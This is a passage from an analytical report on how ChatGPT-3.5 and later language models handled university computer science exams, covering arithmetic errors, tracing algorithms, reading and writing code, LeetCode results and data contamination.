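According to a standard test, *n* tasks will always meet their deadlines if their total share is at most n(2^(1/n) − 1). For three tasks, the bound is 3(2^(1/3) − 1) = 0.780. Their total share of 0.708 is below the bound, so they will always meet their deadlines.

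Suppose a candidate writes 1/8 as 0.25. The total becomes 0.833, which is over the bound. This doesn't prove that a task will miss its deadline, only that the test cannot decide, so the candidate has to start a longer calculation that the question did not need. One such calculation finds the time R at which task C finishes in the worst case. C needs one unit of time for itself and has to wait for every run of A and B that starts before it is done:

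R = 1 + ⌈R/4⌉ × 1 + ⌈R/6⌉ × 2

The brackets mean rounding up. Putting R = 1 into the right-hand side gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Putting in 4 gives 4 again. The calculation stops when a value repeats, so C finishes at time 4.

If the candidate makes a mistake in the first round and writes 5, the second round correctly gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. That value also repeats, so the calculation seems finished, but the answer is wrong.

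### How errors compound

If each step is independently correct with probability *p*, all *n* steps are correct with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 95% each, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The effect on the mark depends on what the examiner rewards. In the table, each step uses the previous result, so once a result is wrong, all later results are wrong too.

| What earns marks | Expected score |
|---|---|
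| Only the final value | 60% |
| Each correct value | 76% |
| Each correct step, even if it starts from a wrong value | 95% |

By the same formula, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter a great deal on long tasks. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance falls to one half after about 14 steps, and at 99% after about 69.

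Real calculations don't fit these assumptions very well. To begin with, a wrong value can become right again by luck. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allow for this in a proof about repeated steps. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, c the highest chance that a wrong value turns into a right one, and s_n the chance that the value is right after *n* steps. Then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε) s_(n−1) + c (1 − s_(n−1))

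The first term covers a right value that stays right, and the second covers a wrong value that becomes right again. As *n* grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. With ε at 5% and c at 1%, the upper limit is 62% after ten steps, close to the 60% without recovery. After 100 steps it is 17%, compared with 0.6% without recovery.

Steps also differ in difficulty. A model is much less likely to make a mistake copying a formula than doing a long division. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 59% of the time, the average is still 95%, but the chance of getting all ten right is 54%, compared with 60% if every step had a 95% success rate. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to applying this calculation to every token a model writes. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant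 context, so the reliability of a long answer depends on a small number of tokens.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then showed them the words one by one and had them keep a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text will also continue a text full of mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The experiment did not include ChatGPT-3.5, but the explanation would apply to it, and in that case 60% is too optimistic.

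However, if errors cluster in a few scripts, more scripts will be free of errors than if they were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a similar pattern, in which a run tends to go either well or badly wrong. It calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right for exams too. The formula explains why long calculations are risky, but it is not suitable for predicting marks.

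### Why language models miscalculate

People add on paper from right to left because carries move in that direction, but a language model writes the answer from left to right. The sum 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999, and 3,456 + 6,544 is 10,000, so a change of one in the last digit changes every digit of the answer. The model can therefore get the first digit right reliably only if it has already accounted for all the carries. Unless it writes out the intermediate steps, it must do this within the fixed amount of computation behind each token.

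The way GPT-3.5 splits numbers into tokens makes calculation harder. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, explain that the model groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. Adding commas to the number makes the model group them from the right, as people do.

| | Tokens without commas | Digit groups with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
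| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

When numbers are written without commas, the first token of their sum covers different decimal places from the first tokens of the numbers being added. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on adding numbers of seven to nine digits, showing it eight solved examples before each problem. The model got 75.6% of the sums right without commas and 97.8% with them. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

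In a larger set of problems, the commas made little difference when the sum had as many digits as one of the two numbers. When the sum was longer than both, as in the table, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries hardly mattered. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, so the model's familiarity with commas does not explain the benefit. Nor does having more tokens to compute with, because separators that kept the left-to-right grouping did not help.

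Few exam questions ask for the sum of two seven-digit numbers, but awkward splits also occur in shorter numbers. In the shoe exercise, 125970 becomes 125 970 and 11520 becomes 115 20. Singh and Strouse tested only addition, so we can only guess whether these splits contributed to the wrong answers in Madrid.

Multiplication is harder. Dziri and colleagues found that ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%, and that accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits. They also confirmed that models learn shortcuts for digits that can be predicted without doing the whole calculation. In 634 × 728 = 461,552, the last digit follows from 4 × 8 = 32 and the first can be estimated from 600 × 700, but the middle digits depend on almost the whole calculation. A wrong product is therefore likely to have a plausible size and the right last digit, which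 makes the error hard for a student to spot.

They also traced where written-out calculations went wrong. A local error is a wrong step with correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct step that starts from a wrong value. In GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 they had trained on worked solutions, almost all the early values were correct, but the share of fully correct values fell towards zero as the calculations went on. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The models could do the single steps but seldom completed a long series of them correctly.

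Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and have not learned a general procedure. Their evidence is that GPT-3, which they trained on about 1.8 million multiplications, became nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Singh and Strouse, by contrast, think that an error that always occurs in the fourth digit suggests a systematic but flawed method, since loose matching to similar sums would produce more varied mistakes.

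Researchers have since studied how other models do arithmetic internally. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model in that study adds using learned rules of thumb and something like a lookup table. One of its internal features responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions in simple sums.

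In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the carries. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. For example, in the shorter sum 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The columns to its right add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal state varies smoothly with quantities like this 1.51. They propose that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of the quantity and rounds it down to get the carry.

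They put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05. An estimate of 1.51 is then safe, because it would have to be off by almost half a unit to change the carry. But if the true value is 1.98, the estimate will exceed 2 about a third of the time, making the digit one too high. The model's errors clustered near whole numbers, as expected under this account.

Qwen3-4B reads numbers one digit at a time, so the account may not apply to GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5's errors may follow a similar pattern. When the numbers were written with commas, it made only 25 errors in 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, it was off by one in the last digit of a token, which is where the carry from the next token arrives.

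Researchers disagree about whether the task or the training causes language models to fail at multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure to ordinary next-token training, which did not lead models to connect digits that are far apart. A model trained by another method did learn these connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Both papers suggest that neural networks can learn to multiply, but that plain text is a poor way to teach them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no single accepted account of how language models do arithmetic.

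None of this explains the error in the determinant. The numbers 286, 36 and 322 are one token each, and ChatGPT added 286 and 36 correctly, but the question required subtraction. ChatGPT may have followed worked examples in which exactly one of the two entries in the second product is negative, so that the last step is an addition. Testing this would require access to GPT-3.5's internal activations, which Dziri and colleagues did not have. In the Madrid study, ChatGPT often set up the right calculation, since the numerical errors disappeared when the researchers asked it for R code and ran it themselves.

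## Multi-step reasoning and running algorithms by hand

ChatGPT-3.5 could write a correct algorithm and then fail to carry it out on a small example. On the Tübingen exam, it did well at writing pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and short proofs. It did badly at applying standard algorithms step by step, although the students found these exercises among the easiest.

### The Tübingen exam, exercise by exercise

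Each of the ten exercises was worth four points. Bordt and von Luxburg later gave GPT-4 the same exam, using the same marking scheme but without blind marking.

| Exercise | Topic | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth rates of functions | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Multiple choice on mixed topics | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Data structures | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Hashing and spanning trees | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Depth-first search | 2.5 | 3 |
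| 6 | Connected components | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Shortest paths | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | Reading and writing algorithms | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | Dynamic programming | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Proving or disproving a statement | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **20.5** | **24** |

ChatGPT-3.5 earned 4.5 of the 16 points on exercises 4 to 7, and 16 of the 24 points on the others.

Exercise 1c required a proof that √n grows strictly more slowly than n^(2/3). ChatGPT divided the first by the second, got n^(−1/6) and noted that this tends to zero, which proves the claim. In exercise 3d it wrote pseudocode that prints the contents of a search tree from largest to smallest. In exercise 8f it wrote an algorithm for the largest distance between any two nodes of a network.

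Exercise 9, which earned full marks, concerns a grid in which entering each cell has a cost. A piece moves from the top left to the bottom right, one cell down or to the right at a time, and the task is to find the cheapest route. Let *c* be the cost of entering a cell, and let *u* and *v* be the lowest total costs of reaching the cell above it and the cell to its left. For cells away from the top and left edges, ChatGPT's rule amounts to

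lowest total cost = c + min(u, v)

The piece must arrive from above or from the left, so the rule takes the smaller of the two costs and adds the cost of the new cell. Candidates had to state the rule and complete the pseudocode, but not fill in all 25 values for the example grid on the exam paper.

Exercise 4a did require candidates to carry out a procedure: placing the numbers 2, 3, 7, 15 and 1 in a table with slots 0 to 10, using the formula (7x + 2) mod 11, where "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. For 2, the formula gives 16 mod 11 = 5, so 2 goes in slot 5. The numbers 3, 7, 15 and 1 go in slots 1, 7, 8 and 9 respectively. No two numbers share a slot, so the rule for resolving collisions isn't needed. From left to right, the numbers should appear in the order 3, 2, 7, 15, 1, but ChatGPT's table had them in the order 15, 7, 2, 3, 1.

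In exercise 5a, candidates had to list the nodes of a network in the order depth-first search visits them. This search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to the last node with an unvisited neighbour. ChatGPT answered A, B, D, F, E, C, G, H. In the next part, candidates had to state when the search enters and leaves each node. ChatGPT's times imply a different order: A, B, D, F, H, E, G, C.

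No network could produce these times under the exercise's rule of taking the earlier letter first, because they show the search reaching both C and E directly from A and going to E first. They otherwise look like the record of a real search, with every number from 1 to 16 used once and the visits properly nested.

Exercise 6b asked for a component graph. In a network with arrows, a strongly connected component is a largest possible group of nodes that can all reach one another. The component graph shrinks each group to a single node. It can never contain a cycle, because groups on a cycle could all reach one another and would be one group. But ChatGPT drew a graph with many loops. Its answer to part d fitted this wrong drawing, so a marking assistant gave it half a point with the note "Folgefehler" (a follow-on error).

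ChatGPT also failed exercises 7a and 7b, which were about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network. They asked for the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes and for the lengths of the paths. GPT-4 got the lengths right.

Bordt and von Luxburg note that ChatGPT struggled wherever the answer had a fixed structure other than pseudocode. It may have misread some of the networks because it received the figures as drawing code. But this cannot explain its trouble with exercise 4a, which consists of a formula and five numbers.

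### Why running an algorithm is harder than writing it

Textbooks and websites describe depth-first search in nearly the same few lines, so a model trained on them can reproduce those lines without running the search. But the order in which the search visits nodes depends on the network. Eight named nodes can be connected in 2²⁸ ways, or about 268 million, even if the connections have no direction. The training data can contain worked answers for only a tiny fraction of these networks.

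A person running the search has to keep track of the visited nodes and the way back, and can mark both on the drawing when working on paper. A language model has to either write this information into its answer or recompute it within the limited calculation behind each token. In exercise 5a, the answer records the visited nodes but not the way back.

The order of writing adds to the difficulty, as it does with carries in addition. If the model writes the table for exercise 4a from left to right, it starts with slot 0, which should be empty. To get this right, it must already have computed where all five numbers go. When it writes pseudocode for the same procedure, it can start with the first step.

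The instruction in the Tübingen prompt to give "short, precise answers" made this worse. Bordt and von Luxburg deliberately did not ask ChatGPT to write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting), because similar techniques might also help students. ChatGPT therefore had little room for working, and might have done better with more. Where it did write out the steps, a single mistake could still make all the later ones wrong.

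### A tree and a search

One question from Joshi and colleagues shows the same weakness without any drawing. The task is to find the postorder of a binary search tree whose preorder is 30, 20, 10, 15, 25, 23, 39, 35, 42. In this kind of tree, smaller numbers go to the left of a node and larger ones to the right. Preorder lists each node before everything below it, and postorder lists it afterwards. Both list the left side before the right.

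The first number in a preorder is therefore the top of the tree. The numbers smaller than 30 form its left branch, the larger ones form its right branch, and the same rule applies within each branch.

| Part of the tree, in preorder | Top | Left | Right | Postorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15 | 10 | none | 15 | 15, 10 |
| 25, 23 | 25 | 23 | none | 23, 25 |
| 20, 10, 15, 25, 23 | 20 | 10, 15 | 25, 23 | 15, 10, 23, 25, 20 |
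| 39, 35, 42 | 39 | 35 | 42 | 35, 42, 39 |
| Whole tree | 30 | 20, 10, 15, 25, 23 | 39, 35, 42 | 15, 10, 23, 25, 20, 35, 42, 39, 30 |

ChatGPT gave 15, 23, 25, 10, 35, 42, 39, 30. It got the right subtree and the root correct, but it left out 20 and put 10 where 20 belongs. The tree has nine numbers and the answer only eight, so counting them would have revealed the mistake. ChatGPT then chose option A, which begins 10, 20, 15 and matches neither its own sequence nor the correct one.

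ChatGPT also accepted the false statement that, in breadth-first search, an arrow to a processed node proves that the network has a directed cycle. Such an arrow shows only that two routes lead to the node. A cycle also requires a route from that node back to the current one. ChatGPT is unlikely to have made this mistake by losing track of the steps, because a counterexample needs only three nodes.

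The false statement closely resembles two true ones. In a network without arrows, meeting a processed node again reveals a cycle, unless it is the node from which the search first reached the current one. In depth-first search on a network with arrows, an arrow to a node that the search has entered but not yet left also reveals a cycle. An arrow to a finished node does not; as MIT's *Quiz 2 Solutions* (2008) explain, it may lead into another branch of the search or further down the same one. ChatGPT may have confused the false statement with one of the true ones, but its verdict alone is not enough to confirm this.

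### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

*CS-Bench* (Song, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that separates knowledge questions from reasoning questions. It has 2,419 computer science questions in each of four languages, or 9,676 in total. Five computer science graduates labelled the questions, counting those that needed in-depth reasoning or calculation as reasoning questions. This gave 6,152 knowledge questions and 3,524 reasoning questions. Over 70% of the material came from sources not directly available online, such as authorized exam papers, or from blog articles that the team had adapted.

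GPT-3.5 scored 55.9% overall on the English version, with a wide gap between the two kinds of question.

| Area | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Data structures and algorithms | 71.3% | 39.2% |
| Computer organization | 60.8% | 43.0% |
| Computer networks | 65.3% | 52.2% |
| Operating systems | 54.4% | 39.0% |
| **All areas** | **63.0%** | **43.5%** |
| Random guessing | 27.4% | 24.1% |

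After correction for guessing, GPT-3.5 scored about 49% overall on knowledge and 25% on reasoning. The gap was widest in data structures and algorithms, where it had its best knowledge score and nearly its worst reasoning score. The Tübingen exam covered the same subject, so the mix of good pseudocode and bad traces there was probably not unique to that exam.

Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify the mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On reasoning questions, GPT-3.5's error rates were 50.4% for concept-related errors, 16.1% for logical errors and 15.9% for mathematical errors. One answer could contain several types. These seem to be percentages of all the questions rather than of the wrong answers, since they add up to less for better models. If so, most of GPT-3.5's wrong answers involved a mistaken concept.

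This suggests that many apparent reasoning failures came from missing or confused knowledge. But GPT-4 itself scored only 62.7% on the reasoning questions, so it may have misclassified many mistakes. It can also be hard to tell an error in carrying out a step from a misunderstood concept. For example, an answer that puts a parent before its child in a postorder traversal could come from misunderstanding the term or from losing track of the steps.

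Saborido-Fernández, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2024), in *ChatGPT as a Solver and Grader of Programming Exams written in Spanish*, give examples of conceptual failure. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API on a first-year exam from May 2023. The course's main instructor marked the answers using the official exam criteria. The model scored 65% with a simple prompt and 51.5% with a more elaborate one, while the 90 students averaged 57.6%.

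ChatGPT-3.5 scored zero with both prompts on the formal specification of an abstract data type, which defines data by its operations and the rules they obey. For a stack, one such rule is pop(push(s, x)) = s, so adding an item and then removing it restores the original stack. It did not produce a formal specification or use proper algebraic notation for the rules, and it often used expressions from the programming language C where the question called for general ones.

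ChatGPT-3.5 scored 16.7% and 0% on a question about a divide-and-conquer algorithm, which splits a problem into smaller ones and combines their solutions. It had to identify the number and size of the subproblems and the computation needed to split and combine them, then compare the algorithm with others. It earned full marks on a question about the running time of a list search. Saborido-Fernández and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few specifications of data types, and that the wording of the divide-and-conquer question may have affected the result.

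### Missing understanding or missing memory

Some researchers think failures like these show that ChatGPT reproduced familiar material without understanding it. Bordt and von Luxburg lean towards this view, arguing that a pass does not imply the understanding one would expect from a human who passed. Their exam topics had good Wikipedia entries and many solved exercises online. Others think the model knew the algorithms but lacked a reliable working memory for carrying them out.

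Unfamiliarity with the topic cannot fully explain the failures, because depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm are among the best-documented algorithms in computer science. ChatGPT failed on the details of particular inputs, where a lack of memory would hurt most. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues also supports the memory explanation, because the models had both the numbers and the method and still got worse as the task went on.

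Results from o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, also support this. Song and colleagues found that it beat GPT-4o by 16.8 points on reasoning questions but only 6.7 points on knowledge questions. It used about 1,200 tokens per reasoning question, compared with 56 for GPT-4o. The longer reasoning probably explains part of the gain, but the two models also differ in training.

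Writing out the reasoning did not help much by itself. Song and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-3.5, five solved examples before each question, which raised scores by an average of 1.5 points. When the examples included written reasoning, the gain was 2.0 points. In the Spanish exam, the elaborate prompt asking for a complete, step-by-step answer did not improve the result on any question. That prompt also made other changes, so it is a weak test of the memory view. The small gain in Song and colleagues' larger experiment is harder to explain if memory was the main problem.

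ChatGPT failed some tasks that required very little memory, such as specifying a data type, which does not involve tracing an input. In Tübingen exercise 1b, it had to choose a condition that ensures one function grows at least as fast as another, but it ticked one that limits the growth from above. It did the next part, the proof about √n, perfectly.

Exercise 10 provides the best evidence of a gap in understanding. A spanning tree connects all the nodes of a network without forming a cycle, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the lowest total edge weight. Candidates had to prove or disprove that if a network has only one minimum spanning tree, then however its nodes are split into two groups, there is a single lowest-weight edge between the groups. A counterexample is three nodes in a row, joined by two edges of weight 1. This network has only one spanning tree, but separating the middle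 node from the other two leaves two edges of equal weight between the groups.

ChatGPT answered that the statement was true and wrote more than a page of proof. It assumed that two edges tied for the lowest weight, argued that a third edge weighed no more than they did, and concluded that this was a contradiction. The third edge could weigh the same, so there is no contradiction. The answer earned one point. A longer scratchpad would not fix this step, although trying a small example first might have helped. Golesteanu, Vowinkel and Dougherty (2024) describe a similar pattern in a course on the theory of computing, where ChatGPT handled common definitions and simple questions but often made nonsensical claims in proofs.

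Altering a familiar problem is useful for testing the two views because it can remove a familiar cue without adding many steps. Exercise 8a did this with quicksort, a sorting algorithm whose best-case running time on *n* items is proportional to n log n. The program first overwrote the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on, then sorted it using the last item as the pivot. On a list that is already in order, that version always takes time proportional to n². ChatGPT gave the textbook answer, n log n, which does not account for the overwriting.

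The renamed procedure in the study by Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues is a cleaner test because only the misleading name changed, and accuracy rose sharply. Memory cannot explain the difference, because both versions involve the same steps. But the result also suggests that ChatGPT could do more than match familiar text, since it usually followed the program correctly without the familiar name.

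ChatGPT was also bad at spotting mistakes in solutions to problems it could solve itself. In the Spanish study, it wrote a recursive function (one that calls itself) that earned full marks. The researchers then asked it to grade five students' answers to the same question, telling it to solve the problem first and compare. It gave 100% and 90% to two functions that the instructor had marked zero. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to revise its answers, it often gave another wrong answer with quite different reasoning, which made them doubt its grasp of the logic.

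The memory view explains the failures on the hash table and the tree traversal well, but not the invalid proof or the effect of a misleading name. ChatGPT-3.5 seems to have had partial knowledge that it applied unreliably, so neither view explains all its failures. GPT-4 solved the shortest-path question on the Tübingen exam with the same prompts, so a better model could overcome some of these failures without extra space to write out its steps. But GPT-4 still scored zero on hashing and spanning trees, and its answer to exercise 10 earned no more than ChatGPT-3.5's.

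## Programming questions

ChatGPT-3.5 was much better at writing programs than at working out what a given program does. On beginners' exercises with clear instructions, more than nine in ten of its solutions worked. When asked what a piece of code would output, a closely related GPT-3.5 model was wrong about half the time.

### Writing code

The web engineering exam at Krefeld, where ChatGPT-3.5 scored 98.3%, included a substantial task to write part of a Python server that manages a business's memberships. Krüger and Gref judged ChatGPT's solution complete and correct. In object-oriented development, which used C++, ChatGPT scored 75%. It had the most trouble with interfaces, which specify the functions that a part of a program must offer. Its code compiled but either did not work properly or did something completely different from the task. A compiler cannot catch such mistakes because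 it checks only whether a program follows the rules of the language.

ChatGPT came close to full marks on exercises for beginners. Kiesler and Schiffner (2023), in *Large Language Models in Introductory Programming Education*, gave it 72 Python tasks from CodingBat, a free practice website, and checked the answers with the site's unit tests, which run the code on various inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. According to the slides *Beyond the Textbook*, GPT-3.5 solved 69 tasks at the first attempt and GPT-4 solved 68. Ouh, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT, Can You Generate Solutions for my Coding Exercises?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 Java exercises with correct solutions and found that its answers were accurate, readable and well organized.

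ChatGPT-3.5 also found standard algorithms easy. In *Benefits and Risks of Using ChatGPT as a Support Tool for Teaching* (2024), Aragonés-Soria, Kotovich and colleagues asked it for Python code for 13 sorting algorithms and 13 data structures, three times each. They rated 82% of the answers correct and the rest incomplete, with small errors that were easy to fix. This check was more lenient than unit tests, because code that ran without an error generally counted as correct.

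The same researchers asked for Java programs based on six design patterns, which are standard solutions to common problems in software design. None of the programs was ready to use, mainly because ChatGPT put everything in one file, but 89% ran after the experimenter split up the file and adjusted some settings.

Larger assignments were harder. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023) tested text-davinci-003, the model that the Yale scripts used, on a Python course with eight projects worth 95 points each. An autograder ran tests on each solution, marked it and returned comments. The model could then revise its work until it earned full marks or stopped making changes.

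| Project | First submission | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Types, variables and functions | 91 | 91 |
| Loops, conditions and text | 40 | 47 |
| Lists and dictionaries | 68 | 80 |
| Classes and objects | 84 | 84 |
| Debugging, testing and packaging | 4 | 9 |
| Files and databases | 80 | 95 |
| Web pages and office documents | 20 | 43 |
| Data analysis | 11 | 56 |
| **Total out of 760** | **398 (52.4%)** | **505 (66.4%)** |

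The published total for the first submissions is 407 points (53.6%), nine more than the sum of the project scores. With test results included, the model's final grade was 67.3%, below the pass mark of 75%. That grade includes four points for reflective texts, which the researchers assumed the model could write.

Advanced topics were not consistently harder for the model than introductory ones. The project on classes asked mainly for basic constructions, while the one on loops required attention to detail. The model struggled with exact output formats, such as a table printed in a terminal, and with data files whose column names differed from the ones the task required. It did worst on debugging and testing, where it earned only nine of 71 points. Several of these activities started from existing code, which the model had to read before it could improve it. The 71 points exclude two activities,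 worth 24 points, that the researchers skipped because they involved more than writing code.

The autograder's comments helped most when they named the fault. When a comment said that a book's page count should be a whole number, the model corrected this and a similar fault that the comment had not mentioned. The model did worse when it had to work out the cause from wrong output. For example, one program had to extract area codes from phone numbers, and the autograder reported that "(53" should not be in the results and that "813" was missing.

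For the invented number +1(813)5550100, the model's slice [2:5] returns "(81", because Python counts characters from zero and stops before the second position given. Moving the slice one place to the right, to [3:6], gives "813", but the model changed it to [:3], which returns "+1(".

Feedback worked better on smaller tasks. *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Piccolo and colleagues in which ChatGPT solved 75.5% of 184 exercises from an introductory bioinformatics course at the first attempt and 97.3% with feedback. *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT struggled with larger tasks in a course on the programming language OCaml, such as writing an interpreter (a program that runs other programs).

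ChatGPT was bad at writing software tests. In the Delft course on software testing, it scored 82% on multiple-choice theory, but Segers found that 62% of its practical answers did not compile and another 19% scored zero. The remaining 19% averaged 34%, for an overall average of about 6%. Aragonés-Soria and colleagues found that most of the Java tests could not run, mainly because they used methods or classes that did not exist. A useful test has to use the program's actual methods and classes and state the right result for each input, so writing one requires reading the program closely.

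### Reading code

Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code*, measured this weakness with 530 questions from three Python courses. The GPT-3.5 model, again text-davinci-003, correctly answered 77.9% of the 172 questions without code but only 59.5% of the 358 with code. Its accuracy on the questions with code depended heavily on the task.

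| Task, for questions with code | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a blank in the code | 11 of 13 | 84.6% |
| Finish a statement | 22 of 27 | 81.5% |
| Other | 106 of 159 | 66.7% |
| Say what the code outputs | 53 of 110 | 48.2% |
| Judge one statement true or false | 10 of 23 | 43.5% |
| Pick out the true or false statements | 11 of 26 | 42.3% |

Code alone does not explain the low scores, because the model got 33 of 40 completion questions right (83%). On the last three tasks in the table, it got 74 of 159 right (47%). Its score on single true/false statements was no better than chance. Savelka and colleagues expected this pattern, since language models mainly learn to complete text. They caution that the questions with code may also have been harder in general.

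The test prompt ended with "The correct answer:", so the model named an option immediately instead of tracing the program first. A student using the chatbot would usually have received an explanation too, and perhaps a better answer.

However, ChatGPT made similar mistakes. Savelka and colleagues showed it a short script that converts what the user types to a whole number and divides it by the number of characters typed. The script prints "Very bad input..." if it tries to divide by zero. They asked what happens when the user enters 0. The input is one character long, so the script calculates 0/1 and prints 0.0, but ChatGPT chose "Very bad input...".

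Division by zero cannot happen in this script, because only an empty input has length zero, and Python would fail to convert that input to a number before reaching the division. ChatGPT answered the question incorrectly even though it explained the script correctly line by line, including the division, and wrote a working version of it from a description. A student who could do both would probably have answered correctly.

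Savelka and colleagues suggest that the training data are the cause. Code reflects what its programmer wanted and determines what the computer does. The data contain many programs with comments about their purpose, but probably few with a record of each step as they run. A model can therefore learn what a piece of code is for without learning to simulate it. This explanation fits both the script, where the line about division by zero suggests that entering 0 will cause trouble, and the misleadingly named swap procedure in the Spanish study. The researchers present it as a hypothesis and propose to test it by comparing questions about a program's intent with questions about its behaviour.

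Savelka (2023), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4*, later examined 125 questions that the GPT-3.5 model got wrong and GPT-4 got right. The most common kind involved error handling, selecting list items by position, or variables whose values change partway through. Many others contained more than ten lines of code or several separate pieces. This method can identify only weaknesses that GPT-4 had overcome. On questions about output, GPT-4 scored 78.2% and the GPT-3.5 model scored 48.2%.

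In one of these questions, the user enters 2 for x and 4 for y. The program replaces x with x // y, then replaces y with y // x, where // means division rounded down. Since 2/4 rounds down to 0, x becomes 0. The program then tries to divide 4 by 0 and stops with an error. Someone who uses the old value of x calculates 4 // 2 = 2, and one of the wrong options was 2.0.

Code length also mattered in Segers's test. ChatGPT scored below chance on the Delft questions about long programs, which contained more than 50 lines of Java. It scored 42% on questions about whether code compiles. It also confused errors that Java reports before a program starts with errors that occur while it runs.

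The code-reading question from Joshi and colleagues, with three pixels and a final value of 15, also depends on a variable, y, which the program changes to 1 after the first pixel.

| Pixel | x before | y before | After adding y | After adding 1 | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

A candidate who overlooks the change to y adds 8 each time and ends with 27. ChatGPT gave the right answer only after the researchers described the context, including the question's subject. Knowing the subject may have helped it interpret the unusual notation for images. But the second answer could have been right by chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts.

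### Two sets of LeetCode problems

Joshi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on two sets of LeetCode problems. It solved 26 of 48 (54.2%) in the first set, without an introductory prompt. It solved 65 of 70 (92.9%) in the second, after the researchers told it that it was a computer science student preparing for technical interviews. They attribute the improvement to this prompt.

The two sets contained different problems, which makes the comparison unreliable. The first covered topics in data structures and algorithms, while the second came from the Blind 75, a widely published list of common interview problems. The researchers tested only two of the four combinations in the table, and separating the effect of the prompt from that of the problems would require all four.

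| | Without a prompt | With the role prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 54.2% | Not tested |
| Blind 75 | Not tested | 92.9% |

The 39-point gap is too large to be luck, but the choice of problems could explain all of it. Saborido-Fernández and colleagues tested a simple prompt and an elaborate one on the same questions from the Spanish programming exam, and the elaborate prompt lowered the score.

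The marking may also have differed between the two sets. In the first set, all 22 solutions that fell short counted as partly correct. In the second, the results table lists no partly correct solutions, which leaves five wrong, but the discussion describes the rest as partly correct.

Including the LeetCode results raises coding accuracy from 53.8% to 73%, and nearly all of that rise comes from the Blind 75 problems. With only the first LeetCode set added, accuracy would be 54% (40 of 74).

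OpenAI's own results for GPT-3.5 were much lower. According to Krüger and Gref, the model solved 12 of 41 easy LeetCode problems (29%) and none of the hard ones. They also cite a study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-3.5 solved 45% of 50 randomly chosen easy problems and 10 of 21 hard ones (48%).

Chance cannot explain the difference on hard problems. OpenAI's hard set had 45 problems, and a model that solves 48% of such problems would almost never fail all 45. The two tests must have differed in their problems, the model version or the way they used it. Krüger and Gref point to the type of problem and the programming language, since Nikolaidis and colleagues got better results in Python and Java. Oddly, ChatGPT did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones in that study. This may be due to chance, since there were only 21 hard problems, but some of the problems may also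 have been familiar from its training data.

### Data contamination

Data contamination means test questions or their solutions were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. Contamination can be partial, since the data may contain only a discussion of the method or a close variant of the problem, rather than the exact problem with its solution.

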